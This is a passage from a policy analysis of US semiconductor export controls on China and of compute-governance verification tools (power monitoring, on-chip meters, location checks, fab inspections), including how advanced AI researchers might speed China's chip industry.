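| The same, with half the trials | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 5.3 years |

Superior intelligence would cut the delay from tool controls by between a quarter and a half, and the time to reach a new node, where most of the gap is knowledge, by between half and three quarters. The inputs to these estimates were judgements, so the comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single number.

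Other controls block different things:

| What the control blocks | What the follower must find instead | How far superior intelligence weakens the control |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Its own fabs, or smuggled chips | A little, through better software and designs that escape the rule |
| Parts and servicing | Spare parts and repair skills | A lot for diagnosis and software, little for precision parts |
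| People | Ability and experience | A lot for ability, much less for experience |
| Spillovers | Lessons from its own production | Partly, by studying rivals' chips and publications |
| Rented access | Its own chips | Hardly at all |

Rules on finished chips depend on technical thresholds, which engineers can design around. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two mistakes in the early American rules. Officials underestimated how far a company could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied on the speed of the links between chips, which a manufacturer could understate or let the buyer raise later. A superior intelligence would probably be very good at finding such loopholes, but it could not produce the chips, so its help would end once officials closed them.

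A servicing ban would reduce output more slowly. By SemiAnalysis's figures, SMIC needs about 30 immersion scanners running continuously to process 60,000 wafers a month. If the scanners lost a fifth of their output each year without ASML's help, they would do about half as much work after three years. Superior researchers could diagnose faults from the machines' records and write replacement software, but they would still need lenses and lasers. China plans to have 25 domestically made scanners by the end of 2027. These could more than cover the loss if they were as good as ASML's, but nobody has shown that they are.

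Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that continued allied and American servicing also helps Chinese toolmakers develop immersion scanners faster, and that existing US rules would allow a response.

The effect of controls on people depends on what those people know. Against a follower with superior AI, a ban on brilliant physicists would lose most of its effect, but a ban on engineers who had spent ten years debugging EUV machines would still matter, as the Shenzhen project's dependence on former ASML staff suggests. A follower cut off from spillovers would also have much higher costs, and better analysis of rivals' chips would offset only part of the increase.

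ChinaTalk estimates that renting provides more than a third of the computing power China can use. Restricting rented access is the control that takes effect fastest, because a foreign data centre can end a contract in a day. Better researchers could do little in response except train models more efficiently or help a customer hide its identity.

No control on this list stops the superior intelligence itself from being taken abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but BIS formally removed it in November. Such a control would have been hard to sustain anyway. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI software are short-lived, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

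### What the controls have done so far

The controls on finished chips were too loose at first to be a fair test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rules. China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen since the rules were tightened. But American companies were also spending heavily on chips, so China's share would probably have fallen somewhat even without controls.

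Controls also cost the countries that impose them. New licensing requirements for the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China, left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Firms in other countries won Chinese orders for chipmaking tools that American companies had to give up, according to a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024). The report recommends that the United States limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join in, whereas the MATCH Act would use threats.

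China has responded to the controls by spending on its chip industry, and the share of equipment that its fabs buy from domestic suppliers more than tripled in three years. It is uncertain how much of that rise the controls caused. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but its fabs had little reason to buy Chinese tools while better ones were for sale.

The controls may also have changed how China develops AI. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest when the announcement restricted chips. Chinese research also shifted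 towards methods that need less computing power.

Jin and colleagues describe these as associations, with good reason. The October 2022 controls came less than two months before the release of ChatGPT, which set off a worldwide rush into language models. Chinese developers who could not easily use ChatGPT would have turned to open models even without the chip controls.

Cold War export controls have a longer record. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Some restricted technology still got through. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987. Yet Soviet computing never caught up. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers, which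 tied its engineers to designs that were already several years old.

The Soviet case is weak evidence about China, which has a huge consumer electronics industry and sells to the whole world. Soviet chipmakers had neither advantage and might have fallen behind even without export controls.

### Buying time or building a rival

Rhodium Group's *all in* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology. Given the dates in the previous section, the bet looks reasonable for AI, since very capable AI would arrive around 2027 and a complete Chinese tool industry between 2033 and 2036 at the earliest. If the next few years decide who leads in AI, the controls would constrain China during those years, before its own tool industry is complete.

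The critics' strongest argument is that a ban on servicing ASML's scanners would give Chinese fabs a strong reason to try the Chinese machines they have so far avoided, so trials on real wafers would begin sooner. These trials take six of the estimated 15 years, so starting them two years earlier could bring the whole industry forward by up to two years.

Supporters of export controls can reply that China is already trying as hard as it can, so extra pressure might add little. But China's EUV project began after the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale to China, so it could be an example of the reaction that critics fear, although the timing alone doesn't prove this.

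The disagreement is largely about timing. If powerful AI arrives by about 2030, both the ban on EUV machines and the limits on finished chips look worthwhile, because China could not replace either in time. If it arrives after about 2036, controls may have left the United States with a rival that no longer needs to buy from it. The servicing ban is the hardest to defend on these grounds, since the scanners would take years to wear down under it and Chinese toolmakers might start benefiting immediately.

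Controls also work only as long as governments keep them in place. Within two years, the United States has abandoned one major rule, suspended another and reopened sales of the H200, so any estimate that assumes steady policy until 2036 is optimistic.

### How compute governance would work

Export controls determine who gets chips. Compute governance also includes efforts to find out what people do with them, partly to verify an international agreement to limit dangerous AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for focusing on chips. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect them. Governments can deny people access to chips. And computing power is easy to measure, unlike the quality of an algorithm.

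Present laws mostly rely on companies to report honestly. The European Union places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 calculations, for instance, but it has no independent way to check the count. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms that might help. Some of the main ones are:

| Mechanism | What it shows | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Possible now |
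| Power monitoring | Where large groups of chips are running | Possible now, but only roughly |
| Software that recognises AI training | What kind of work the chips are doing | Possible now if the data centre cooperates |
| Identity checks on large customers | Who is really renting the chips | Near-term |
| Meters inside chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research |

Power monitoring suits the largest sites. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Huawei's Horinger data centre draws more than 1,100 times as much. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

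Software that recognises AI training runs has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. But if 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one flag in six would be correct, so inspectors would need a second source of evidence. Nobody has tested the software against people who are trying to fool it.

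#### Controls inside the chip

Meters would count a chip's calculations and could stop it when it reached a limit. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which allows a certain amount of work and then requires a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Another design seals a guard processor in a case with the AI chip and sends all data through it. This design is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to use the counters already in Nvidia's chips, but these were designed for finding bugs, so an owner could interfere with them.

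No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that wide use would take four more years. If they started at the end of 2026, meters would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Superior researchers could have helped China build a complete tool industry sometime between 2033 and 2036, so the meters might arrive barely in time or slightly too late.

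The second stage may take less than four years. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has a meter, chips made before the change would hold only 16% of the total after two years, though that would still be a very large number of chips. Chinese chips would have meters only if China agreed to install them, so the method depends on either a treaty or a continued lead by companies willing to cooperate.

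Checking a chip's location is simpler, because a trusted computer can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the computer. A nearby computer could therefore confirm that a chip in Malaysia was not in China. The check would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip, so the remote-access rule matters too.

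The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among location checks, on-site audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act calls only for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive unannounced. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, one of which is a full year after the act becomes law. Rehman has no legal training and commented on the March 2026 version, but the point about predictable audits does not depend on legal detail.

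No seal or meter will stop a determined government forever. Ansari thinks the aim should be to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible.

### Watching fabs, and the warning they give

Fabs look like good places to inspect because they are few and large. One proposal that Ansari reviews would use electricity readings to check that a fab had shut down. Inspectors could also count lithography machines, compare the wafers going in with the chips coming out, and ask toolmakers for their sales records. These methods all depend on new production being slow and visible.

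The physical times in earlier sections suggest how much warning they would give if the party already had a working process.

| What the party does | First visible sign | Time from that sign to finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a new fab with bought tools | Construction | 24–30 months, or about 12 if it builds as fast as Samsung did in 1983 |
| Switches an existing advanced fab to banned chips | New reticles inside the fab | About 6 months |
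| Runs a secret production line | Perhaps none until a data centre starts up | None |

Raising yields on a new process would normally add one to two years, but superior researchers might shorten that. A switch inside an existing fab is harder to catch. If inspectors came once a year on a fixed date, a fab could switch the next day and have about six months of finished chips before they returned. If they came at random, four times a year on average, the chance of no visit in a given six months would be e^(−2), or about 14%.

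A secret chip line could be small. By SemiAnalysis's figures, one immersion scanner running half the time could print about 1,000 7nm wafers a month. If each wafer gave 21 good large chips, the line would make about 250,000 chips a year. At half an H100 each, that is roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 times what Horinger holds. The line would also need many other machines, a cleanroom and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. Its output would be only about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, too little to change the balance between countries. But it might be enough for one dangerous project if a treaty had banned such projects everywhere else.

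Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every immersion scanner, and ASML installs about 130 a year. This is possible while a few companies make all the scanners, but it would become much harder once China made many of its own, unless China also let inspectors into its toolmakers.

#### Chips from an unexpected direction

The American rules of 2022 were meant to keep China from making chips more advanced than the 14nm and 16nm nodes, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7nm processor that SMIC had printed without EUV. Analysts could cut open and study that chip because the phone was on sale. They could not do this if a government kept such chips in its own data centres.

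Superior researchers would make surprises more likely, since they could explore methods that others had dismissed. They might find a way to make good AI chips from two-dimensional materials, or with old machines that inspectors hadn't bothered to count. They would still have to wait for physical processes. Yuanjiwei, for example, expects to need about three years to get from its pilot line to 5nm-equivalent chips. Three years is plenty of warning, but only for inspectors who know that a small line with 8-inch wafers matters.

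Data centres' power use is a useful second check, because every chip needs electricity no matter how it was made. At Horinger's rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if a new kind of chip used a tenth of the power, the same site would draw 21 megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre.

An agreement would therefore have to tolerate some hidden computing power, and its members would need to decide how much was safe. That amount would shrink as AI methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given task fell by two thirds each year, a secret line's annual output of 125,000 H100-equivalents could do as much two years from now as 1.1 million could do today.
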